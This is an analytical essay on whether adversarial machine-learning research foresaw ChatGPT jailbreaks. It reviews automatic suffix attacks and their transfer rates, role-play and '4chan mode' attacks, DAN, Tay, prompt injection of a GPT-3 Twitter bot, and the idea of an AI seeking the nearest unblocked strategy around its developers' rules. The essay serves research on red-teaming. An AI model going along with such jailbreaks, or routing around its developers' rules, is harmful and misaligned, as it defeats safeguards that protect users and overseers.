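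The most useful numbers come from *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler et al., 2022). The researchers trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone got hurt, and paid contractors to write text that would get past it. They then trained the classifier on the contractors' successes and repeated the process. Adversarial training raised the time a contractor needed to find a failure from about 20 minutes to 44 without special tools, and from 13 minutes to 26 with software that suggested edits.

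The paper rightly presented this as progress, but the same figures could have worried anyone planning a public launch. People were defeating a safety system with text they had written themselves, and several rounds of training had only doubled the time they needed. At 44 minutes per success, a thousand people as skilled as the contractors would find more than 1,300 failures in an hour. The comparison with ChatGPT is rough, because the contractors had practised and were attacking a filter with one narrow job, while ChatGPT's users were attacking a general chat model. Even so, of the robustness results described here, this one came closest to predicting how easy jailbreaking would be.

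### How much the argument proves

The argument strongly supports the claim that jailbreaks would exist. Moving from images to chat models mostly favours the attacker, who no longer has to keep changes small. But *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a view that jailbreaks might be easier to prevent than image attacks. An image classifier has to be able to give every label in the right circumstances, while a chat model needs only to avoid certain behaviour in all circumstances. A model that refused every request would have no jailbreaks. When asked whether text would be easier to defend, Carlini also agreed that it might be, since there are far fewer possible texts than possible images, but he worried that no one would be able to tell whether a defence had worked.

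Neither consideration is enough reason to expect the safety training to hold. A chatbot that refuses everything is useless, so it has to separate the requests it should answer from those it should not, which is a classification problem even if no one formulates it as one. Networks had often failed at much simpler classification problems, so a developer in November 2022 should have put the chance that some user input would defeat the refusals very close to 100%.

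A careful reader of this research could have expected either that amateurs would break chatbots quickly or that experts would do it slowly. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as rare "pockets" that are hard to find by sampling at random near an image, and their experiment with noise supports this. A developer guided by that description would have expected an attacker to need gradients, or at least a good substitute model, to break a chatbot. The older research on spam suggested the opposite. Spammers had no access to the filter's weights, changed their wording by hand and learned from what got through. ChatGPT's users worked more like the spammers, but spam filters were much simpler systems, and most later research concentrated on gradient-based attacks.

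The argument from images also does not predict what form jailbreaks would take. Researchers had shown that readable text could mislead a model, as Jia and Liang did, and that gibberish could make one produce racist text. The argument gives no reason to expect one kind of attack over the other, let alone fiction and role-play over other readable text.

Uncertainty about how easy a chatbot is to break could change a release decision. Suppose a million people use a chatbot and one in a hundred tries to break it. If one in a thousand of those who try has the skill to succeed, ten people will. If half of them do, 5,000 will. The prediction that some input will make the chatbot fail is true in both cases, but the company might reasonably launch in the first and hold back in the second.

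Developers also had some reason to discount warnings from this field. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that researchers have let attackers assume almost anything while requiring defences to be nearly perfect. In one of their examples, a doctor or nurse attacks software that flags suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker is assumed to have the software's internal details and to know which records colleagues asked for in thousands of requests. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor would see about 140 such requests a week, while the attack needs more than 24,000. They recommend protecting the whole system, for instance by monitoring for the unusual activity that precedes an attack. Their paper came out after ChatGPT, but the 2021 criticism of AutoAttack shows that people already had similar doubts. A manager who had read many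 papers like the hospital one might have concluded that adversarial attacks were mainly a laboratory problem.

The history of failed defences was more useful in practice than the claim that adversarial examples exist. Developers had repeatedly tested their own defences and found them strong, only for outsiders to break them. A company that took this seriously would have asked outsiders to attack its chatbot before launch and given them time to adapt to its safeguards. It would also have treated each patch as provisional until people had tried to get round it.

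Carlini advised the alignment researchers to choose problems they could solve without first solving adversarial examples. For a company launching a chatbot in 2022, that would have meant working out how much harm the model could do if its refusals failed, and using the answer to decide whether to release it.

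## The view that the research predicted a different kind of attack

Someone can accept that jailbreaks were bound to exist and still deny that adversarial machine learning predicted them in any useful way. On this view, researchers spent nine years preparing for experts who use programs to make tiny changes to an input, but the actual attackers were students asking chat models for stories. The best evidence for this view comes from the researchers' own experiments. Six months after ChatGPT's launch, their strongest automatic attacks on text still usually failed against a small chat model, while amateurs were breaking much larger ones by hand.

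### Expected and actual attacks

An attacker in the standard image setting has to keep changes to the image small, but ChatGPT's users rewrote their requests completely. Researchers who studied only small changes learned nothing about which large changes work best, and nearly all the early jailbreaks were large changes.

The attackers also searched in different ways. A gradient gives a program a direction in which to change each pixel or token, but no explanation. A refusal from ChatGPT is less precise, but a person can read it, guess what triggered it and reword the request. DAN's users did this, so although they were also searching for a damaging input, they relied on what the words meant.

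Researchers had also studied attackers without access to the weights, so that access is a smaller difference than it first seems. They paid much less attention to attackers who had no program.

Adversarial examples and jailbreaks differ most in what the attacker wants. Someone who gets a classifier to label a cat "guacamole" wants a wrong answer, while someone who asks a chatbot how to hotwire a car wants a correct answer that the model is supposed to withhold. Because a jailbreak puts the model's abilities to a forbidden use, the possible harm grows as models improve. Carlini and colleagues noticed this in experiments where they got a small model to give advice on a serious crime. The advice was poor, but they warned that a more competent model might give advice someone could use.

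The attackers were also different. Running a gradient-based attack takes both programming skill and some knowledge of machine learning, a combination few people have, while a student wrote the DAN prompt in an hour and a half.

A developer who prepared for the attacker the research predicted would have kept the model's weights secret, limited automated queries and perhaps checked for text that no person would write. OpenAI did keep ChatGPT's weights secret, but none of these precautions would have stopped a user from getting around the model's restrictions by asking for a poem.

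### Why researchers studied small changes

Researchers settled on small changes largely because this made attacks easier to score. Scoring an attack requires the right answer for each picture. If the attacker changes each pixel of a cat photograph by no more than 1%, the picture still shows a cat, so a program can count the classifier's mistakes automatically. If the attacker may submit any picture, a person has to look at each one and decide what it shows.

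*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) states that Goodfellow and his co-authors meant the small-change setting as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and that they hoped a solution would carry over to harder problems. This account is probably reliable, because Goodfellow also co-wrote the 2018 paper.

The defenses did not carry over to other kinds of attack. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best-defended classifier of handwritten digits, which came from Mądry's group and which nobody had broken under the usual rules. When they altered only the background of each image, leaving the digit easy to read, the classifier got every image wrong. They also drew a single straight line across the image at a random angle. This attack required no knowledge of the model and typically caused an error within about six attempts.

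The numerical limit was also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is almost invisible, but it changes many pixels a great deal, so the standard rules would usually forbid it.

A shared measure let researchers compare their results directly, and Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers on defences that followed the same rules. Many of these papers claimed to improve security, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find one real product or service where an attacker would have to make an undetectable change to cause harm. Goodfellow added in a separate note that research on small changes could still be useful basic science if it revealed how deep networks work. That is a fair defence of the work, but the research did not help companies predict what their users would try.

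### The best automatic attacks on text

In June 2023 Carlini and colleagues used three language models to test whether automatic attacks could defeat safety training. GPT-2 had no training in chatting or refusing requests. The version of LLaMA they used could chat but had no safety training. Vicuna was a version of LLaMA that its developers had fine-tuned to avoid toxic and otherwise harmful output.

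For each test, Carlini and colleagues took an ordinary conversation from a public collection and chose one to three tokens of toxic text for the model to produce. The attacking program could choose up to 30 tokens of the user's message, and the attack succeeded if the toxic text appeared anywhere in the reply. They chose toxic language mainly because a computer can check for it fairly easily, so the need for automatic scoring shaped this experiment too.

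They ran two published attacks, ARCA and GBDA, both of which need the model's weights. ARCA was the stronger one and improved on the method behind the universal triggers of 2019. Its success rates were:

| Model | Safety training | Attack text before the question | Attack text after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | 67% | 84% |
| LLaMA (chat version) | No | 2% | 61% |
| Vicuna | Yes | 6% | 8% |

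GBDA's success rate was no higher than 16% on any model and at most 1% on Vicuna. Even these figures are slightly generous, because one of the counted successes was a response in which Vicuna produced the required swear word followed by a statement that it was kidding.

The results for LLaMA, which had no safety training, make it less clear from Vicuna's results that safety training works, though Carlini and colleagues called it an effective defence against existing attacks. When the attack text came before the question, the attack succeeded slightly less often on LLaMA than on Vicuna, so something other than safety training must have been defeating it. When the text came after the question, the success rate was 61% on LLaMA and 8% on Vicuna, and the fine-tuning probably explains some of that difference.

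ARCA was published in 2023, so anyone who had run such a test before ChatGPT's launch would have used a weaker attack and probably gotten an even more reassuring result.

### Tests with a known solution

An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on problems they knew had a solution.

The researchers looked for phrases that GPT-2 almost always continues the same way, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". But if the text before the name contains an opening bracket, GPT-2 may close the bracket instead. The researchers put up to a million different token sequences in front of each phrase and recorded the rare ones that changed the next word. They then gave the attack an unusual word as its target and had it search for any sequence that would produce that word.

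Trying sequences one by one was certain to work, since the researchers had found the solutions that way. ARCA solved only 11% of the problems, or 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens. GBDA solved 3%, or just under 10% with the larger allowance.

These results show that the attacks often missed solutions that existed. They do not prove that solutions existed for Vicuna, because the problems used GPT-2 and harmless words. Carlini and colleagues looked for evidence about safety-trained models in systems that accept pictures as well as text. These systems convert a picture into lists of numbers like the ones they use for words, so an attacker can use the ordinary gradient-based attack on images.

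"Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?" tested adversarial images on three open systems, one of them in two versions, and got the intended toxic output every time. One version had been trained with RLHF. The attack started from random noise and had no limit on how much it could change the image, although the changes it needed were small. In one example, a model answered a request for an abusive letter with a polite one, but wrote an abusive one when the request came with an adversarial image.

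The pictures proved that some internal inputs could defeat the fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search would find text with the same effect, but they could not be sure, because a picture can produce internal inputs that no sequence of words can.

One of the field's first major papers on attacking chat models acknowledged that people had already jailbroken ChatGPT by hand, with role-play or by posing as researchers. It described these successes as anecdotes that were hard to study scientifically, and instead studied attacks that did not have to make sense to a reader. That was a reasonable choice for an experiment, but it left out the attacks that were already working.

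### An automatic attack succeeds

The next month, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the conjecture. The paper's program used open models' gradients to search for a string that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model more likely to comply.

They searched for a string using 25 harmful requests and then tested it on 100 new ones. On Vicuna, a single string worked for 98% of the new requests. On Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, another string worked for 84%. In the same test, GBDA, one of the two attacks that had failed in June, worked for 6% on Vicuna and 0% on Llama 2.

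The strings also worked on commercial models whose weights Zou and colleagues had never seen. They tried 388 harmful requests on each model, first with no attack and then with several strings they had found on open models:

| Model | Request alone | Best single short string | At least one string works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
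| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The exact values are uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The figures for Google's PaLM 2 are not quite comparable with the others, because for that model Zou and colleagues checked eight answers to each request and counted a success if any answer complied. They suspected that the attack did well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which would make Vicuna an unusually good substitute for those models. That could help explain why Anthropic's Claude 2 resisted the attack so much better, but better safety training could also explain it.

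People still had an advantage in one part of the experiment. Some requests to GPT-3.5 failed even with the strings appended, so one of the researchers reworded those requests by hand, spending at most 30 seconds on each. Nearly all then succeeded.

### The eight-month gap

By the end of July 2023, the kind of attack the field expected had succeeded against chat models, about eight months after a kind it had not expected. The later result was a success for the older research, because a program had used gradients to find the damaging inputs, and they transferred to models whose weights were secret. After that, it was very hard to argue that jailbreaks were a separate problem and that safety-trained models resisted true adversarial examples.

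The order of events still counts against the research as a guide to how easy jailbreaks would be to find. OpenAI had less than a day to study its users and improve its safeguards before someone found a jailbreak, but it would have had most of a year if finding one had required gradients.

But the gap probably makes the automatic attack look harder to build than it was. Researchers needed an open model that resembled ChatGPT, and Vicuna came out only in March 2023, four months before Zou and colleagues used it. Zou and colleagues also wrote that every part of their method had existed before in a very similar form, and that combining the parts carefully made it reliable.

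A comparison in "Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" (2023) supports this view. The paper tested AutoPrompt, a search method from 2020, with the same goal as the paper's own attack. The string AutoPrompt found worked for 98% of new requests on Vicuna, but only 35% on Llama 2. So a method that was two years old when ChatGPT appeared could defeat at least one safety-trained model once it was given the right target.

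The choice of target seems to have mattered a lot. AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time when it had to make Vicuna produce an exact harmful sentence, and 95% of the time when any answer that complied with the request would do. Carlini and colleagues had asked for particular toxic words, which may partly explain why their attacks did so badly. ChatGPT's users only wanted an answer and had never cared about its exact wording.

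Zou and colleagues took the target for their program's search partly from people who wrote jailbreaks by hand, who had already noticed that a model which starts to agree tends to carry on. The specialists had therefore borrowed an idea from amateurs. The universal triggers of 2019 would have led people to expect the reverse, because experts had found those strings and others could only copy them.

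### Critics inside the field

Some researchers had been saying for years that real attackers would not keep to small changes. If they were right, the field had produced two forecasts, and judging it only by the more popular one would be unfair.

Gilmer and colleagues made the case most fully, more than four years before ChatGPT. They defined an adversarial example as any input that an attacker designs to cause a model to make a mistake, a definition that Goodfellow and others had published on OpenAI's blog in 2017. This broad definition is older than the first jailbreaks, although most papers used the narrow one.

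They then asked what attackers of real systems need. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get the video past software that looks for copyrighted material. The viewers are on the attacker's side and will put up with a cropped or distorted picture, so the change doesn't have to be subtle. A spammer has no original message to alter and can write whatever delivers the advert. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

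Gilmer and colleagues criticised papers that often gave the example of a stop sign that someone alters slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. They pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it instead. This is easier, works in any light, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, since the wind can blow them down.

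The case that most resembles the first week of ChatGPT is "Not Hotdog", a popular joke app for phones that decided whether a photograph showed a hot dog. Users who fooled it posted their successes on Twitter, including one with a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. They had no access to the model, presumably no special expertise, and no reason to hide what they were doing. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that people who control the whole input can find errors quite easily in only a few attempts. They recommended that developers deal with such simple attacks before worrying about attacks by experts.

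*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, September 2018) proposed a contest with no perturbation bound. The defender's model would answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain" for each picture. Attackers could submit any picture that a panel of people unanimously agreed was a bird or a bicycle, and they won if the model confidently gave the wrong answer. To stop defenders from abstaining every time, the rules required an answer on at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures.

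The rule about abstaining would suit chatbots too, since a useful test of their safeguards has to penalize needless refusals. The contest also dealt with the scoring problem by paying people to judge the pictures. In other ways it stayed close to the older research, starting with its task, which was classifying images. Attackers also received the model's full code and weights, because the aim was to find a model that made no confident mistakes rather than one whose mistakes were hard to find.

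Paul Christiano and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the proposal, had also co-written an early paper on training models from human preferences, the approach that OpenAI later used to teach ChatGPT to refuse. Christiano worked at OpenAI at the time of the proposal. This is relevant to what developers could have known, because it means at least two people understood both the training method and the case for testing models without a perturbation bound.

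### Attackers who guess

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still found it unclear how the standard threat model applied to real deployments. The most detailed evidence came from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, which Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues posted on 29 December 2022. That was four weeks after ChatGPT's launch, so the paper does not count as a forecast. But all its main evidence dates from before the launch, and the idea came from a research seminar in July 2022, where people from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess".

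Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses image classifiers to recognise fake login pages. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers went through about half of these pages before they had 100 that looked like attempts to fool the detector.

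The attackers had used crude tricks, altering the style of the company's name, blurring or cropping its logo, or leaving the name out. Phishers had used some of these methods for decades, and none needed a gradient. However, the sample contains only pages that left the detector unsure, so it would miss an attack that made the detector confidently wrong. The researchers admitted that they could not rule out gradients. In the slides for a talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) answered the question in its title with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

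In a 2021 contest, people had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners, two scientists from the security firm Kaspersky, sent 320 queries to the detectors and took 42 days. Someone working alone sent 608 queries and finished in 12 days. Both relied on what they knew about web pages. Research papers usually measure the effort of an attack by the number of queries, and by that measure the slower team was more efficient.

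Academic research looked very different from these cases. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 88 papers on attacks and defences published at the top security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 63% used images, 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, and 20% included an experiment on a real system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) suggests that the difference persists for software that watches networks for intruders. It cites Apruzzese for the point that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such software.

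### How near the critics came

The critics came much closer than most of their field to predicting how easy the attacks would be. Gilmer and colleagues described untrained people who defeat a public system within a few attempts, partly for fun, and ChatGPT's first users fit that description well. A developer who believed them would have expected members of the public to break the chatbot before experts did.

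Apruzzese and colleagues' work on Facebook helps explain why a chatbot was an especially easy target. Facebook's spam defences check in turn for automation, fake accounts, unusual behaviour and forbidden content. Someone whose post disappears usually cannot tell which check caught it, and may not find out straight away. ChatGPT's users saw the result of every attempt within seconds and could try again at once. The paper does not make this comparison, but its evidence supports it.

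The same evidence could also have reassured a developer. Apruzzese and colleagues reported that many companies gave adversarial machine learning low priority. The head of AI at Sophos, a security firm, asked why he should put adversarial examples first when so many more common attacks already got past detection. A manager could have taken the evidence as one more reason to ignore the field, and missed the implication that a product might be easier to break than the research suggested.

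The critics were only partly right about the form attacks would take. They expected attackers to make large, obvious changes and rely on ordinary knowledge of the subject, as role-play attacks do. But nearly all their cases involve a system that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and honest mail, and none involves a system that an attacker could persuade. Gilmer and colleagues explicitly treated a successful attack as one that causes a labelling error. A spammer disguises a message so that the filter mislabels it, whereas someone who asks a chatbot to play a character may disguise very little and instead gives the model a reason to answer.

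Gilmer and colleagues' closest example is probably a voice assistant that obeys a command hidden in a television advert. The attacker is an outsider and the device's owner is the victim, so the example resembles prompt injection more than a jailbreak. They also wrote that if an attacker could reach the goal without causing a labelling error, it would be a sign that their framework had overlooked something important about that system.

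The researchers advised developers, in effect, to let people with no special training attack a system however they liked, and to count how many attempts they needed to succeed. A developer could have done this without knowing what form the attacks would take. Within a day of ChatGPT's launch, users had tried it themselves and found that asking for a story was often enough to get around the model's restrictions.

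## The view that the useful warnings came from outside adversarial machine learning

Gilmer and his colleagues wanted developers to let untrained people attack a system and see how quickly they succeeded. People had been doing this to chatbots since at least 2016, sometimes at a company's request. A developer who wanted to know what jailbreaks would look like could have skipped the research on image classifiers and looked at how the public had treated earlier chatbots, what paid testers had got newer ones to say, and how hobbyists steered GPT-3. An idea from AI alignment theory also suggested what would happen after the first patch.

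### Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn habits of speech from the people who wrote to it. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down. Fortune (2016) reported that many of the people who provoked these messages came from the message boards 4chan and 8chan.

Peter Lee, a senior Microsoft executive, wrote that before launching Tay the company had built filters, run studies with varied groups of users and stress-tested the bot. He said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but made a "critical oversight for this specific attack". He did not explain what the oversight was. The Future of Life Institute (2016), an AI-risk organisation, wrote within days that Microsoft had apparently not expected people to provoke Tay on purpose.

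Accounts of why Tay failed differ. Fortune wrote that Tay had learned its views from hostile conversations, while Engadget's *Microsoft shows what it learned from its Tay AI's racist tirade* (2016) described a weakness that let a dedicated group make Tay repeat vile statements. Tay is a closer precedent for ChatGPT if it was repeating what users told it to say than if it was learning from them. Learning from users would have little bearing on ChatGPT, because its weights did not change during a conversation.

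In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) argued that Microsoft should have foreseen the failure. Their argument concerns "learning software", meaning any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. Developers cannot fully test such a program before release, because it keeps changing once the public starts using it. They concluded that a developer should expect surprises and limit the program's contact with the public until it has been tested for much longer. They had published similar warnings in 2008 and 2011, so they were not relying on hindsight alone.

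Their central claim was that the developers should have anticipated that Tay might do something they had not anticipated. That would have been true of almost any failure, so it is not much of a forecast. Their practical advice was better. They suggested that Microsoft could have had people check Tay's messages before publishing them, at least on the first day. The public would then have seen nothing offensive, and the attackers would not have known whether their attempts had worked. OpenAI could hardly have checked each of ChatGPT's replies by hand, but it could have followed their other advice and released the chatbot to a small group first.

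Tay was a good guide to how easily the public would break a chatbot. Ordinary internet users broke Tay in under a day, largely as a prank, and some of them organised on forums. But their attacks gave little indication of what people would type to break ChatGPT, because nobody had trained Tay to refuse requests the way OpenAI later trained ChatGPT to.

### Paying people to attack chatbots

In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook (2020) paid crowdworkers, who do small tasks online, to chat naturally with a bot while trying to goad it into an offensive reply, as Tay's users had done four years earlier. They collected 5,784 conversations of about 14 messages each.

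One comparison should have worried anyone who planned to make a chatbot safe by fine-tuning it on good conversations. Facebook had trained a model on Reddit discussions and then fine-tuned it on politer conversations. In ordinary chat, fine-tuning cut the share of replies flagged by an automatic filter from 8.1% to 1.8%. Under attack, the fine-tuned model did no better than the original. Human judges found 55% of its replies acceptable, compared with 57% of the original's.

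Xu and colleagues then trained a separate filter on the attacks they had collected, and the share of acceptable replies rose to 94%. But the test conversations came from the same collection exercise as the training data. Workers wrote them to defeat the chatbots and had no chance to adapt to the new filter.

The experiment also showed that testers' results depend on their instructions. Many workers began with swearing or openly offensive statements, which existing filters caught easily, so Xu and colleagues rewrote the instructions to suggest open questions about sensitive subjects. After that, the odds of an offensive reply roughly doubled by the workers' own ratings, though independent raters found an increase of only about a fifth.

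Workers had more success later in a conversation, apparently because they had learned the particular bot's weak points. Those who did well on their first task were also more likely to come back for another. The people who later revised DAN on Reddit learned from refusals in much the same way.

### A program that discovered hypothetical questions

In February 2022 a team mostly from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, replaced the human attackers with a language model. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) opens with Lee's sentence about the critical oversight, so at least one large developer still had Tay in mind. The team attacked a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. The chatbot relied on written instructions to behave well and had no safety training.

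In this method, one language model writes questions, the chatbot answers them, and a classifier decides which answers are offensive. The first half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. Perez and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the question-writing model for questions that got offensive replies. In the most aggressive version, the rate rose above 40%, and 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", typically asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Before this training, some of the successful questions had asked what the chatbot would do with a day free of rules or consequences.

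Ten months later, ChatGPT's users were similarly describing imaginary situations in which the usual rules did not apply and asking it to answer from within them. In his game of persuading ChatGPT to suggest crimes, Willison advised players to talk about an "opposites world" or about evil characters in a novel. The DeepMind program had converged on hypothetical situations because they worked, without being instructed to look for them.

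The paper also gave advice that developers could have used. Perez and colleagues noticed that the chatbot went along with questions that had objectionable premises, and recommended giving it more examples of a speaker who rejects the premise or declines to answer. Like Willison in his game, they found that one offensive reply made later ones more likely, and they advised ending such conversations early.

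The resemblance is limited. The Gopher chatbot had no trained refusals to overcome, and many of its offensive replies were insults, crude jokes or remarks about spying on people. Saying what one would do if invisible is also very different from giving instructions for a crime. Perez and colleagues expected to miss things. They wrote that outside attackers need only one success, while the company has to stop every attack, and that outsiders may find a class of harm the internal team never considered.

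### Anthropic's "4chan mode"

The most direct warning came from Anthropic. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attacks on the company's chat models. Some models had only a prompt to guide them, while others had gone through RLHF, the method OpenAI used for ChatGPT. After each message the worker saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one, which gave every attempt two chances to succeed.

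Workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. These ratings are rough, because reviewers of a sample of the conversations often disagreed about what counted as success. On a separate automatic score, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other kinds of model did not. A developer could reasonably have found this encouraging, although even the largest RLHF model gave some harmful replies.

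The warning is in the study's discussion of its limitations. Anthropic's staff had also attacked the models informally and found successful methods that the crowdworkers had not tried. They called one of these methods "roleplay attacks". They asked the RLHF model to play a malevolent character, and its helpfulness led it to agree. When they asked it to enter "4chan mode", it produced the kind of offensive material that people post on 4chan.

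This passage appears in the version of the paper dated 22 November 2022, eight days before ChatGPT's launch. Anthropic had posted an earlier version in August. Other developers had three months to act on the passage before the launch if it was already in the August version, but only about a week if Anthropic added it in November.

Of the works described here, the paper by Ganguli and colleagues came closest to describing the jailbreaks of ChatGPT's first week. It covered the right kind of model and the right kind of attack, including the invented mode, and offered a reason why the attack worked. But it gave the attack only one short paragraph, with no figures on how often it succeeded and no discussion of what the public might do with it.

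### Whether a larger crowd would have found it

Anthropic's crowdworkers made tens of thousands of attempts without producing an attack that a few employees had found informally. One possible explanation is that there were too few attempts. Suppose each attempt has a small chance p of finding a new kind of failure, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n attempts finds it is

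1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a one in 100,000 chance of triggering the failure, 38,961 attempts have about a 32% chance of finding it, and a million have a chance above 99.99%. A company could therefore test on Anthropic's scale, probably miss the failure, and then be almost certain to see it soon after a public launch.

The odds were even worse for role-play, because only 7,871 of the attacks were on RLHF models. On the same assumptions, that many attempts would have had about an 8% chance. The rest of the workers were talking to models with less training to resist them, so they had less need for a trick.

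But the attempts were far from independent. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some reused a template, asking for an insulting word for one group of people after another. It may be more realistic to assume that each person has a fixed set of ideas. If one person in a hundred would think of role-play, a group of 324 has a 96% chance of including at least one who would. A group of 50 has only a 40% chance, and ten thousand more attempts by the same 50 people would hardly raise it.

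A bigger problem with explaining the gap by numbers is that role-play was not hard to find. If it had been a one-in-100,000 discovery, a thousand informal attempts by Anthropic's staff would have had about a 1% chance of finding it, and ChatGPT's users would not have found several versions of it on the first day. Something must have made the crowdworkers much less likely than other people to try it.

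Their pay and instructions probably explain much of the difference. Most of the workers received between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they earned more by finishing quickly than by inventing something new. The instructions asked for creativity but gave a list of sample topics and told workers to keep to one topic per attack, which encouraged them to think more about which subject to raise than about how to get around a refusal. Nobody told them which model they were talking to, and most conversations lasted no more than four turns, so they had little opportunity to study one model, as Xu's workers had done with some success.

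The models could write computer code, but Ganguli and colleagues also saw no attempt by the workers to get a harmful program out of them. They acknowledged that they could have suggested this in the instructions, which they said they had kept open-ended to encourage creativity.

ChatGPT's users had different incentives. They chose the task themselves, and a new trick could win them attention online, which was part of what SessionGloomy wanted from DAN 5.0. Anthropic did not repeat its experiment with different pay or instructions, so this explanation remains a guess, though Xu's results make it plausible. If it is right, a few dozen testers might have discovered role-play without the help of a million users, provided the company paid them for new methods and let them work on one model for as long as they liked. Having more people would still help find rare attacks.

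### Persona prompts and "Simulators"

People who used GPT-3 could easily think of role-play, because they already routinely gave the model a character. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to continue text, so a user who wanted a good answer had to write an opening that a good answer would naturally follow. Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell explained how to do this in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) and suggested, among other techniques, naming a suitable person. A user could ask what Mahatma Gandhi or Ayn Rand would say about a moral question instead of describing in detail how the model should approach it. The name can replace that description because the model has already learned a great deal about the person from its training text.

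A user could just as easily try to jailbreak a model by naming a character who would answer anything. Reynolds and McDonell could not have known whether that would work on a model with safety training, because GPT-3 had none. Anthropic's "4chan mode" later showed that it could work.

In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus published the essay "Simulators" on the online forum LessWrong. It argued that people should distinguish a language model from the characters that appear in its output. The model predicts text, and in doing so it can produce many characters with different aims. On this view a polite assistant is one of those characters, and refusing is something that character does. A reader could have inferred that a different character might not refuse, an idea that researchers have since tested by looking for personas inside models. But janus was writing mainly about models without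 safety training, and was trying to explain what they are rather than predict how the public would misuse a chatbot.

Persona prompting both foreshadowed the role-play jailbreaks and helped cause them. Walker got the idea for DAN from a forum where people were already giving ChatGPT characters. A developer who read such forums for an evening would have known that users enjoyed giving models characters, and would probably have guessed that some would choose badly behaved ones. The forums would have been less helpful for predicting that users would press "try again" or politely insist.

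### Prompt injection in September 2022

That September the public also attacked products that companies had built on GPT-3. Riley Goodside, well known on Twitter for his experiments with prompts, demonstrated prompt injection there. Within days, Twitter users were trying it on a bot that the jobs site Remoteli.io had set up to reply to posts about remote work. They got the bot to make ridiculous statements, and it soon went offline.

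Willison named prompt injection on 12 September. Four days later he published "I don't know how to solve prompt injection", and the next day "You can't solve AI security problems with more AI".

The attackers wrote in plain English and copied one another's wording, mostly for amusement, as ChatGPT's first jailbreakers did less than three months later. That similarity makes these attacks useful as a warning, even though they did not test safety training. Tay's users had behaved the same way in 2016, but the September attacks were on OpenAI's own model.

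### The nearest unblocked strategy

Well before ChatGPT existed, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, had described a reason to expect patches to fail, which he called the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. In one of his examples, developers build a powerful AI to make people happy, find that it plans to give them heroin, and forbid heroin. The AI still ranks its options by the same goal, so its new highest-ranked plan is likely to be whatever is most similar to the old one but not covered by the rule, such as giving people a different drug. Each further rule changes the plan only slightly.

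Yudkowsky's argument was about an AI that searches for ways around its developers' rules. In a jailbreak, users search for ways past the model. The argument still applies fairly well, because it depends only on someone or something looking for the best remaining option after each patch. DAN's users behaved this way, keeping the idea and changing the wording.

A developer who accepted the argument would have expected a patch against one prompt to lead to a slightly different prompt, but could not have used the argument to predict what the first prompt would look like or how long it would take to appear. The argument also assumes that the developer blocks attacks one at a time. If safety training could teach a model to recognise what all role-play jailbreaks have in common, an attacker might have to change the prompt much more to find one that still worked.

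### Choosing the warnings afterwards

Hindsight bias is a particular danger with sources as varied as these. The formula for many attackers also applies to many texts. If someone searches 200 texts, and each has a 1% chance of resembling role-play jailbreaks by luck, there is an 87% chance that at least one will.

Perez and colleagues also tested whether their chatbot would leak its training data, give out real people's phone numbers as its own, and speak more offensively about some groups than others. Ganguli and colleagues mentioned disinformation and extremist writing. A developer who took all of these concerns seriously in early November 2022 would have had a long list of risks and no obvious reason to put role-play at the top.

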